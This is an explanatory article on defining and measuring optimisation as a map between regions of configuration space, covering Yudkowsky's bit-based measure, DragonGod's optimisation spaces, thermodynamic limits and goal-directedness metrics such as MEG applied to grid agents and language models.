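# Optimisation as a mapping between regions of configuration space, and its use in arguments about AI risk

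## What the definition says and what it is for

In AI safety research, optimisation means a process that takes a system from a large region of its possible states into a small region that ranks higher by some criterion. Examples include a commuter driving to work, an engineer designing a car, a chess program winning a game and natural selection producing a wing. These processes work very differently, but each leads from many different starting points to a few high-ranking outcomes. The definition belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems.

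The standard illustration comes from the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will go at each junction, let alone the whole route, but can predict before getting into the car that it will arrive at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of town and had to take entirely different turns.

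Ordinary prediction starts from the present state, as when an astronomer takes the planets' current positions and runs a model forward step by step to find where they will be. Some simple systems allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without tracing each turn, and we can find its face at minute 37 just as easily. The visitor, by contrast, can predict the destination of the drive but not the steps along the way, and does not need to know the starting address. The prediction relies instead on knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it and knows the city.

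Yudkowsky makes the same point with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player guessing Kasparov's next move can only name the move that looks best to them, and would name the same move for any lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger grandmaster therefore doesn't help the weak player predict single moves. It does let them predict that the game will end in a win for Kasparov, a vast class of final positions that excludes every draw and loss.

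Some readers of the essay found none of this remarkable. One pointed to pinball, where everybody knows the ball will end in the hole even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. Another pointed to a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes the temperature of the room predictable but not the times when the heating comes on, because those depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat objection seems correct, but it doesn't undermine the definition. It makes the airport case unmysterious by showing the same pattern in a device without a mind. Pinball is a harder case because a falling ball also goes from many starting points to one end, and writers on the subject still disagree about whether it should be called an optimiser, as a chess champion is.

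### States, regions and rankings

A configuration space is the set of all states a system can be described as being in. For the drive, it might be every position of the car in the city, and for the chess game, every arrangement of the board. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses a larger example, all the ways to arrange the roughly 10²⁹ atoms of a Toyota Corolla. A region is any subset of the configuration space. The arrangements that form a vehicle are one region. Running cars are a smaller region inside it, and running cars with a working air conditioner are a smaller one still. Even the region of vehicles is a tiny part of the space. Someone who drew one arrangement at random in every Planck interval, a unit of time far shorter than any clock can measure, would wait many times the age of the universe for a wagon with wheels.

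Calling a region small requires a way to measure it, usually a probability measure. This gives every region a number between 0 and 1 and the whole space the number 1, and the probability of two non-overlapping regions together is the sum of their separate probabilities. If a space is finite and all its states are equally likely, measuring a region amounts to counting its states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, by DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that counting can mislead when states are not equally likely. Suppose a system starts in a region with many states and ends in one with few, but the second region is more probable. The system was likely to end up there anyway, so its arrival is not a sign of optimisation. In infinite spaces, counting does not work at all. A procedure for finding square roots may take any positive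 number to a narrow interval around the answer, but in the mathematician's sense that interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line.

The last ingredient is an ordering, which ranks configurations from worse to better by some criterion and may contain ties. For the drive, it could have only two ranks, "at the airport" and "anywhere else". An ordering determines which of two configurations is better but does not measure how much better. It does not have to exist in anyone's mind.

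A toy system has sixteen states, each named by its rank from 1 (the best) to 16 (the worst). Without the process under study, each state has a probability of 1/16, and these probabilities form the baseline distribution. The process sends every state from 9 to 16 to state 3. States 9 to 16 are the basin, the region of starting states from which the process reaches its target, and state 3 is the target region. Under the baseline distribution, the basin has a probability of 1/2 and the target region has a probability of 1/16. State 3 ranks above every state in the basin. An observer who knows the process but not which basin state the system started in can still name the final state, just as the airport visitor could. What happens to a system that starts in states 1 to 8 is a separate question, because those states lie outside the basin.

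### Why the unit is the bit

Researchers usually measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities that remain. Singling out one of the sixteen states takes four bits, because four halvings reduce sixteen states to eight, then four, then two, then one.

The base-two logarithm of a number is how many times it must be halved to reach 1, so the base-two logarithm of 16 is 4. For a region of probability p, the number of halvings, or bits, is log₂(1/p). A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two, 1/1024 gives ten, and one in a million gives about 20. The number of bits need not be whole. When the process leaves the toy system in state 3, the measure counts every state at least as good, which means states 1, 2 and 3. Halving the sixteen states twice leaves four, and halving them three times leaves two, so a region of three states corresponds to between two and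 three bits.

Logarithms are easier to work with than the probabilities themselves, which soon become too small to handle. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book at random until they make a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Narrowing a space to 1/8 of its size and then to 1/32 of what remains leaves 1/256 of the original, which in bits is 3 + 5 = 8.

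### Two narrower meanings of the word

In computer science, an optimisation problem consists of a function to minimise or maximise and a set of permitted inputs. An optimisation algorithm is a program that finds the best input or something close to it. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) gives the example of a program that calculates the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. The program starts with a guess of 1.0, where the slope of the function is −4. It moves the guess downhill by one thousandth of the slope, to 1.004, and repeats this step until the slope is almost zero, at about 1.41421.

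Numerical optimisation of this kind is one instance of the broader idea, because the computer is a physical object that starts with any of a wide range of guesses in its memory and ends with a single number there. The broader idea also covers many processes, such as natural selection, that move a system up an ordering without a written function or a list of inputs to search.

Maximising a utility function differs from optimisation in this sense. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a maximiser chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, whereas an ordering gives only ranks. A maximiser must also make the best choice available, while the process in the toy system counts as an optimisation process even though it never reaches state 1 or 2. Yudkowsky makes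 the same distinction about the Corolla. Some arrangements of its atoms would make a faster, safer and more economical vehicle, so the car is not optimal, but it is optimised because its designers had to hit a tiny region to get a working car at all. He introduces utility functions to judge plans with uncertain results. For example, ranks alone cannot determine whether a one-in-ten chance of state 1, with state 16 otherwise, is better than the certainty of state 3.

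### Where the definition came from

The idea took its present form in blog essays that Yudkowsky wrote in autumn 2008. *Optimization*, dated 13 September, described optimisation as hitting a small target in a large space and proposed measuring it in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* developed the measure on 27 October. Yudkowsky preferred "optimisation process" to "intelligence" because he wanted the term to cover natural selection too. In June 2020 Flint shifted the emphasis from the improbability of the final state to the behaviour of the whole system, particularly whether it keeps heading for the same target when disturbed. The explicit map between regions comes from a set of short notes by DragonGod, probably written around January 2023. One of them, *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, treats an optimisation process as a map from one "macrostate" (a set of configurations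 grouped together) to another. It says that one must specify the space, the probabilities and the criterion before stating an amount of optimisation.

### Why AI researchers want it

Arguments about advanced AI tend to stall on whether a machine can really think, and Yudkowsky's definition was meant to get past that question. In *Optimization* he says that the concept of a powerful optimisation process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a system's outputs lead to everyone's death, it doesn't help to object that the system is mechanical and therefore not intelligent. Equally, a system with only a weak ability to move the world up its preference ordering can do little good or harm, however rich its inner life. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a similar point about consciousness, since a chess program reshapes the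 board to suit its goals without being conscious. The case for sufficiency is stronger for predicting what a system will bring about than for working out how to repair it, because an engineer who wants to change the outcome has to know something about the mechanism.

The definition also focuses on results rather than equipment. Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed rating a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He replies that these should be counted as resources used. He suggests dividing the optimisation achieved by the resources used, and reserves the word "intelligence" for that efficiency. By this measure, evolution has achieved a great deal but is still stupid by human standards, because it took billions of years and whole ecosystems to produce results that engineers approach with far fewer resources.

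The definition also does not require a single agent. When a reader objected that a car-maker's success depends on the society around him, Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of processes and not only of optimisers, since a nuclear power plant takes several crews, an economy and a history of science. One can therefore ask how far a process has moved the world without first deciding where the process ends and its surroundings begin.

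The definition also leaves the ordering open, so two equally strong processes may push the world towards regions that people would rank at opposite ends. The argument that powerful AI is dangerous starts from this independence of ability and direction. Good predictors, by contrast, converge. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a webcam aimed at the sky. Almost any AI that becomes good at predicting the webcam's view will expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid, because the same sky determines which predictions are correct. Orderings need not converge in this way, because there is no outside standard they have to match.

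Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to strongly optimise an environment. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, the group says it wants a very general definition of optimisation because it hopes to prove theorems that hold for all optimising systems, then apply them to particular AI systems without engineers or regulators having to learn the mathematics. The value of this research programme for safety depends on whether the theorems are strong enough to distinguish between real systems.

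### An unsettled definition

No formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted, as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges. According to the group's overview, *Optimization*, researchers do not agree on the informal idea either. Some of the disagreement is about whether to look at an improbable final state or a tendency to recover from disturbance, and some is about whether an ordering carries enough information.

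The search for an agreed measure of optimisation has gone on for years. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asked LessWrong's readers whether one existed, and one reply dismissed Yudkowsky's measure as having little practical use. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) hoped for something like what the mathematician Claude Shannon did for information when he turned a vague notion into a quantity measured in bits. The post compares several candidate measures but doesn't settle on one.

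The terminology varies. Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" to mean a number of bits, while Dovetail uses it to mean optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. DragonGod prefers "work" for the difference in bits between the starting state and the final one.

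## Writing a process as a map from one region to another

In mathematics, a map is a rule that assigns one output to each input. To write a process as a map, we list its possible starting states and the state that each one leads to. DragonGod does this for optimisation in a set of notes, first describing a setting called an optimisation space and then stating the condition that a process in it must meet to count as optimisation.

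### DragonGod's construction

In its first version, an optimisation space consists of:

- a configuration space X
- a collection of events, which are the subsets of X that have a probability
- a probability measure P on those events
- one or more objective functions, each of which gives every configuration a value, with lower values counting as better
- a basin B and a target region A, both subsets of X, with P(B) at least as large as P(A).

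An optimisation process is then a map o from the basin B to the target region A such that f(o(x)) ≤ f(x) for every configuration x in B and every objective function f. No objective is worse at the end than at the start. This condition applies only to the start and end configurations, so the process may pass through worse ones in between.

The sixteen-state toy system fits this pattern, with the rank as its only objective function. Its basin (states 9 to 16) is more probable than its target region (state 3), and every state in the basin moves to a lower-numbered state.

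Having several objectives makes the condition much stricter. If the objectives for a car are speed and fuel economy, a redesign that makes it faster but causes it to use slightly more fuel does not meet the condition, however large the gain in speed. Some collections of objectives make improvement impossible. If one function rewards low weight and another rewards high weight, any car that scores better than another on one function scores worse on the other. DragonGod calls such a space degenerate.

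DragonGod requires every subset of the basin and the target region to be an event. This works for sixteen states but not for the usual distributions on a line, because some subsets of an interval are too irregular to have a length. It is enough for B, A and each set of configurations at least as good as a given one to be events.

Even a process that does nothing satisfies the conditions. Let A be the same region as B, and let o leave every state where it is. Then P(B) equals P(A), and because nothing changes, no objective gets worse. Requiring P(B) to be strictly larger would exclude this case but not similar ones. Suppose a process leaves states 1 to 8 alone and moves state 9 to state 8. Its basin has a probability of 9/16 and its target region 8/16, so the process meets the stricter condition, although it changes only one state in nine.

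DragonGod later removed the basin and the target region from the optimisation space, because two processes on the same space can have different basins, and anyone who knows the space, the objectives and the process can work the regions out. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* had kept them because there seemed to be no sensible way to measure the amount of optimisation without them. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* solves this by giving each configuration its own macrostate, the set of all configurations at least as good as it on every objective. The process becomes a map between macrostates. In the toy system, a run from state 12 to state 3 maps the macrostate containing states 1 to 12 to the one containing states 1 to 3.

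This revision makes the condition on probabilities unnecessary. If the final configuration is at least as good as the starting one, then anything at least as good as the final configuration is also at least as good as the starting one. The final macrostate therefore lies inside the starting macrostate and cannot be more probable. Doing nothing still satisfies the definition, but the two macrostates are now identical, so the work is zero bits.

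### Why size means probability

DragonGod compares B and A by probability because counting fails in infinite spaces. One example of such a space comes from an old method for finding the square root of two, which takes a guess x, replaces it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeats. A guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The method works from any positive guess. If we stop within 0.001 of the root, the basin is all positive numbers and the target region is an interval 0.002 wide.

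The two are the same size if we measure size by counting, because we can pair each number inside that interval with exactly one positive number and leave none over. For the numbers t between 0 and 1, the rule t/(1 − t) gives such a pairing, because its value increases from 0 without limit as t approaches 1. We can use the same rule for the narrower interval after stretching it to run from 0 to 1.

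Length does not help much either. The positive line is infinitely long, so every finite interval is an infinitely small share of it, and a target a thousand times wider would seem no easier to hit. We also can't make all positive numbers equally likely, because every interval of length one would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero or infinity, not 1.

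We therefore have to choose a distribution that favours some guesses over others. If guesses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the target interval has a probability of about 0.0005. With a mean of 100, the probability is about 0.00002. The basin has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the process qualifies either way, but it narrows the space about 25 times more under the second distribution. A reader of DragonGod's note suggested using numerosity instead, a way of counting that makes a part of an infinite set smaller than the whole. This would restore the difference in size, but it would not help when some states are more likely than others.

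The square-root problem also shows why DragonGod was right to separate the basin from the space. The program that Flint describes in *The ground of optimization* computes the same root by moving downhill in steps of one thousandth of the slope. A short calculation shows that it reaches the positive root from any positive guess up to about 15.9. From a guess above about 22.4, it overshoots by more each time, and the guesses grow in size without limit. Averaging works from any positive guess, however large, so two methods for the same task on the same space have different basins.

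### Processes with random outcomes

Many processes can end in different states even when they start from the same one. To describe them, we need a map from each starting state to a probability distribution over final states. For any starting state x and any region R, this map gives the probability that the process ends in R. An ordinary map is the special case where, for each starting state, all the probability is on a single final state.

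It is less obvious how the condition that nothing gets worse should apply when outcomes are random. Suppose the toy process moves a system in any of states 9 through 16 to state 3 with probability 0.9, and to state 16 otherwise. A strict version of the condition would require every possible outcome to be at least as good as the starting state. The process fails this test because it can move a system from state 9 to state 16, which is worse.

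A looser version compares distributions. For every rank, the chance of ending at that rank or better must be at least as high as the chance of starting at that rank or better. If the eight starting states are equally likely, the process passes. For example, the chance of being at rank 15 or better rises from 7/8 to 9/10. If the process went wrong one time in five, it would fail, because that chance would fall from 7/8 to 8/10. The looser version seems more useful, since even a good surgeon leaves some patients worse off. Its drawback is that the result depends on how likely each starting state is.

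Deterministic processes can also produce random maps. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, groups the exact states of a deterministic system into coarser ones. The probability of moving from a coarse state R to a coarse state S is the fraction of the exact states in R that lead to S. If R contains four exact states and three of them lead to S, the probability is 3/4. This works well only if the next coarse state doesn't depend on how the system reached the present one. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, writes in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* that random processes and deterministic systems that preserve probabilities are essentially the same objects, and that one can convert either into the other.

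### Why reversible physics cannot shrink a region

The idea that machines go from many states to few predates its use in AI safety. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby argued that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium. In a passage quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, he reasoned that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that settles into an equilibrium goes from more states to fewer.

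This cannot be true of the complete state of an isolated physical system. In classical mechanics, such a state determines the system's past as well as its future, so two different complete states can never lead to the same one. The toy map breaks this rule, because a system in state 3 could have come from either state 9 or state 16.

Liouville's theorem expresses the same limit for continuous systems. A classical system's phase space is the set of all its possible states, each of which gives the position and momentum of every particle. As the states in a region of phase space evolve, the region may stretch and fold into thin filaments, but its volume stays the same. The equivalent in a finite system is that eight states always lead to eight states.

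The philosopher of physics John Norton uses Liouville's theorem in *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* to argue that the demon cannot work. The demon is an imaginary being that operates a tiny door between two chambers of gas, letting molecules through in only one direction so that the gas collects on one side. Norton argues that a demon that reliably moved the gas far from equilibrium would have to compress a large volume of the combined phase space of gas and demon into a small one, which the theorem rules out.

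The theorem also restricts DragonGod's construction. Suppose X consists of complete states and P is proportional to volume. The states in B keep their volume as they move into A, so A must be at least as large as B. The definition requires B to be at least as large as A, so the two regions must be the same size.

A process can still improve some states under this restriction. A reversible rule could send state 9 to state 1, state 10 to state 2, and so on through state 16 to state 8, raising every state in the basin by eight ranks. But states 1 to 8 must then move to 9 to 16, the only places left. Under any reversible rule, the average rank of all sixteen states stays at 8.5, so if some starting states improve, others must get worse.

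Liouville's theorem applies to volume, not to every probability measure. If the baseline distribution makes state 9 common and state 1 rare, a reversible rule that swaps them takes a probable region to an improbable one.

### Moving the entropy elsewhere

A process can narrow the range of some variables if it widens the range of others. Suppose the toy system sits beside a memory with eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7, which starts at 0. If the system starts in state 9, it moves to state 3 and the memory stays at 0. If it starts in state 10, it moves to state 3 and the memory changes to 1, and so on up to state 16, which changes the memory to 7. The eight starting joint states lead to eight different joint states, so a reversible rule can do this, even though the system alone goes from eight possible states to one.

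Entropy measures uncertainty about a state. For N equally likely states, it is log₂ N bits, so the system has lost three bits and the memory has gained three. This works only because the memory began in a known state. If all eight of its states had been equally likely, there would have been 64 possible starting pairs, but only eight pairs have the system in state 3.

Daniel C describes three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of a system without breaking this rule. It can release waste heat into the environment, record the system's state in its own memory (as in the example), or use information it already has. If the memory starts with a correct copy of the system's state, only eight starting pairs are possible. Setting the system to state 3 still leaves eight pairs, so no entropy has to go anywhere else. But the agent must have used up blank memory earlier to make the copy.

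A record with a pattern can be stored in less space, because a short program can regenerate it. Daniel C argues that an agent can compress such a record and reuse the space it frees, so the agent's capacity to optimise depends on the length of the shortest description of its memory's contents. No general method exists for finding the shortest description, so this is a theoretical limit that an engineer could not calculate.

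### Yudkowsky's switch and the price of a bit

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will decide the fate of the world. It is at either 0 or 1, nobody knows which, and 1 is the good position. An operation that forces the switch to 1 removes one bit of entropy from it. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so the bit has to go elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggests radiating a single photon of waste heat into space.

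A simple reversible rule would leave the switch alone if it was already at 1, and otherwise turn it to 1 and emit the photon. Whether a photon was emitted then shows the switch's old position. The two joint starting states lead to two different joint end states, but the switch is at 1 in both end states.

This counts as optimisation because people care about the switch and not about the photon. Yudkowsky concludes that if our preferences did not separate the things we care about from everything else, the second law would prevent us from optimising at all. That seems too strong, because a reversible process can move a region of complete states up the ordering, as when states 9 to 16 go to states 1 to 8, even though it cannot shrink the region. It cannot improve the average position in the ordering when every complete state is equally likely at the start.

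The minimum energy such an operation requires is called Landauer's bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. One bit corresponds to a physical entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2 to offset one lost bit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

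Sending eight equally likely states to one removes three bits, so it requires at least 3kT ln 2 of energy, or about 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. At that minimum, one joule would be enough for more than 10²⁰ such operations. The calculation assumes that the states have equal energy and that the process does not use an existing record of the starting state.

Landauer's bound on the heat a process must release depends on how many states merge, not on whether the result is good. Sending states 9 to 16 to state 16, the worst state, releases the same minimum heat as sending them all to state 3. Sending each of them to a different state from 1 to 8 need not release any heat, although every one of them improves. We therefore cannot tell from a process's waste heat how much it has optimised.

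### Where to draw the boundary and how much detail to include

The switch operation maps two states to one if the system excludes the photon, and two states to two if the system includes it. Both descriptions are correct, but only the first map is a contraction.

Flint defines an optimising system as a physically closed system, containing both the optimiser and the thing it optimises, that tends to evolve from a broad basin to a small set of target configurations. If the description includes every molecule and "small" refers to volume, Liouville's theorem rules this out. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley and stops, friction warms the ground and the air. The complete states with the ball at the bottom and warmer surroundings take up at least as much volume as the states it started from. The target region is small only if we describe the ball's position and leave out the molecules,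 so Flint's definition needs a coarse description as well as a closed system.

Moving the system's boundary can also change the target. For example, a satellite may have thrusters that correct its orbit. If the thrusters are part of the system, the map leads from slightly wrong orbits to the planned one. If they count as outside interference, the map leaves out their corrections. Without those, air drag gradually lowers the satellite, so the map leads from a low orbit to wreckage on the ground.

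How much detail the states need depends on the process. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) compares two cases on an imaginary planet. In one, space probes land and roll to the bottom of craters, and a model of the surface's shape is probably enough. In the other, a rocket carries samples back to Earth. Its flight depends partly on the chemistry of its fuel, so its states must include the arrangement of atoms into molecules.

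Irrelevant detail in a description can make a process look stronger than it is. A program that sets an eight-bit number to zero maps 256 possible states to one. If the number has 64 bits, the same operation maps about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states to one, though the task is hardly more difficult. An analyst could make the basin as large as they liked by adding idle variables that the process resets to zero. Choosing the simplest adequate description would limit this, but analysts may disagree about which description is simplest.

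### Can an ergodic system optimise?

Reversibility also raises a worry about the long run. In an ergodic system, nearly every trajectory divides its time among regions in proportion to their size. For example, if the toy system cycles through states 1 to 16 in order and then returns to state 1, it spends one sixteenth of its time in each state, wherever it starts. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, Altair worries that nobody can optimise the state if the dynamics necessarily mix up the whole space.

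Ergodic systems differ in how thoroughly they mix. In one of Altair's examples, a point moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. Over time it visits each arc in proportion to the arc's length, but a small arc of starting points always stays a small arc. Another example doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. An interval of width 1/1024 spreads over the entire range in ten steps, so rough knowledge of the starting number soon becomes useless for predicting later values.

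The worry also depends on the system being able to reach every state from any starting state. If states 1 to 8 formed one cycle and states 9 to 16 another, a system that started among the top eight would never leave them, so whoever set the starting state would have a lasting effect.

Dovetail replies in *Defining optimization* that optimisation can be temporary. The group accepts that trajectories in an ergodic system eventually spread out, so in one sense optimisation is impossible there. But it notes that the laws of physical systems are often ergodic, and that we regularly see what looks like optimisation in them.

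The sixteen-state cycle shows how both can be true. Eight steps take a system from state 9 to state 1, or from state 16 to state 8. Over those steps, the rule meets DragonGod's conditions with states 9 to 16 as the basin and states 1 to 8 as the target region. After eight more steps, every system is back in its starting state, so a map of this kind needs a stated duration.

In large systems, the temporary phase can last an extremely long time. Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that an isolated classical system with a bounded phase space almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. Suppose a box contains a hundred gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. About one arrangement in 10³⁰ has all of them in the left half. If the gas took up a new random arrangement a trillion times a second, such an arrangement would occur about once in 40 billion years, roughly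 three times the age of the universe. A car contains vastly more particles, and rust will destroy it long before its starting state could be expected to recur.

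## Choosing the ordering and the baseline

To measure how much a process has optimised a system, we need the map, an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline distribution that gives the probability of each outcome without the process. The same physical event can count as strong optimisation under one choice of ordering and baseline, and as no optimisation under another.

### Orderings invented after the fact

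Suppose someone flips a fair coin thirty times and gets a jumbled string of heads and tails. That exact string had a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If we rank it above every other string, the flips count as thirty bits of optimisation. We can do the same for any system by waiting to see where it ends up and then ranking that state at the top. The triviality objection is that every process is an optimisation process if any ordering is allowed.

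Yudkowsky raises the coin case himself in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he asks how we know that no mind wanted that string. His answer draws on minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the explanation with the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. By this standard, we should posit a goal only if stating the goal and the system's power to reach it adds less to the message than it saves in describing events.

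The coin fails this test. Listing the flips takes thirty bits, and naming the string as a goal takes those thirty bits plus a few more to say that there is a goal.

The drive to the airport can pass this test. Suppose the city has 1,024 equally likely destinations, so recording where each trip ended takes 10 bits. Naming the airport as the driver's goal also takes 10 bits, and stating that the driver has a goal and reliably reaches it might take another 20. After three trips to the airport, the two descriptions are equally long. After ten trips, the list of destinations takes 100 bits, while the description based on a goal still takes 30. Yudkowsky calls this kind of gain an epistemic profit. We use some of our evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, what it aims at and how strong it is, and the idea is worth having only if it explains more than that.

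Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out the goal. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is as informative as "it wants to land heads". In the drive to the airport, knowing the goal lets us predict that the driver will turn round after a wrong turning, which a list of past destinations does not. This condition depends on the observer, since a mind that could model every neuron in the driver's brain would not need the goal. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats the condition as more about knowledge than physics.

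Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explicitly adjusts for the complexity of the goal. Her approach measures how rarely a program drawn at random would do as well as the system, where each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A program may contain a statement of its goal, which adds to its length. Suppose a 1,000-bit planner can pursue any goal we write into it. The whole program is 1,050 bits long with a 50-bit goal and 1,500 bits long with a 500-bit goal. If no shorter program does as well, the second scores about 450 bits higher for the same planning ability. Kosoy therefore subtracts the length of the goal's shortest description, which leaves 1,000 bits in both cases.

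This subtraction also removes the credit for invented orderings, because a goal that lists everything a system did is as long as the list. Its drawback, apart from the lack of any general method for finding shortest descriptions, is that their lengths depend on the language. A language with a short word for one particular string of thirty flips would make that string a cheap goal. This problem fades for long records, since switching between two general-purpose languages changes any shortest description by no more than a fixed number of bits. (John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses description length in another way, defining optimisation itself as a reduction in the bits needed to encode a system's state.)

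### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of the test that a computer can run on small problems. It starts from philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores a goal by how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has that goal than by guessing at random.

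In their example, a mouse stands between two ends of a grid. The cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, we assign a utility of +1 to reaching it and −1 to ending up at the other end. We then need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. Assuming perfect competence would rule out clumsy mice, so the measure covers every level of success a mouse could have, using the most random behaviour that achieves each level.

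For a single decision, these behaviours have a simple form. Each action gets a weight of exp(β × its expected utility), and its probability is its share of the total weight. When β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action almost every time. The β that best predicts this mouse is ln 2. The weights are then 2 and 1/2, so the predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is 2/2.5, or 80%. The score is

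MEG = average of [ln (predicted probability of the action taken) − ln (1/n)],

where n is the number of actions available. For this mouse it is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and for one that always moves towards the cheese it is 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits they are about 0.28 and exactly 1.

The score adds up over successive decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A system that acts at random scores zero, and so does any system with respect to a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead. If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables and take the highest score that any utility function over them achieves.

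They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts at one end of the top row and earns ten points if it reaches the other end. It loses ten points for landing on one of the cliff squares in between, and one point for any other square. 30% of the time, a wind blows the agent one square closer to the cliff.

In the first experiment, an otherwise optimal agent took random actions on a fixed share of steps. Its score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 with 10% random actions, 0.20 with 50% and 0.001 with 80%. When the program could search for the best-fitting utility function, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large for an agent that acts optimally on nine steps out of ten. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas an agent acting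 at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour.

The second experiment used optimal agents and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to the task becoming easier: more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one the experimenters had set.

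MEG does not penalise complicated goals, so it avoids trivial results by measuring goals over variables other than the system's own actions, such as its position on the grid. If we let the goal refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just like the coin whose string we rank first. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to score a language model for goals about the text it produces. Leaving out the variable a system really pursues, however, makes the score misleadingly low. The researchers also mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative way to avoid trivial results.

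### Disputes and follow-ups since 2024

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases involve goals the agent cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. These cases give their argument only weak support, because when every action has the same expected utility, behaviour provides no evidence about the goal and zero is a reasonable score.

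Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and these goals all score the same in a grid where they lead to the same moves. Their example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese also raises a practical problem, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's. A model with a single agent no longer applies, and the computation needed for the game-theoretic replacements grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a model. MacDermott and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy. Yudkowsky's test also requires only a good and economical fit.

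A low score can mean that a system lacks ability, even if it is trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by dividing

(actual performance − random performance)

by

(performance with full use of the system's abilities − random performance).

One of their tasks is to build the tallest two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, using noisy measurements. With four blocks, two picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17 cm. A model that can measure perfectly but builds towers averaging 16 cm therefore scores 0.5. If it can only measure well enough to average 16 cm, it gets the full score of 1 for the same towers.

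Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the subtasks separately. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most did not fully use their abilities. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

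*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds the agent's internal beliefs to the comparison. If a mouse runs to the wrong place because it believes the cheese is there, it is still pursuing cheese, but a measure that uses only the cheese's true position would lower the mouse's score for that move.

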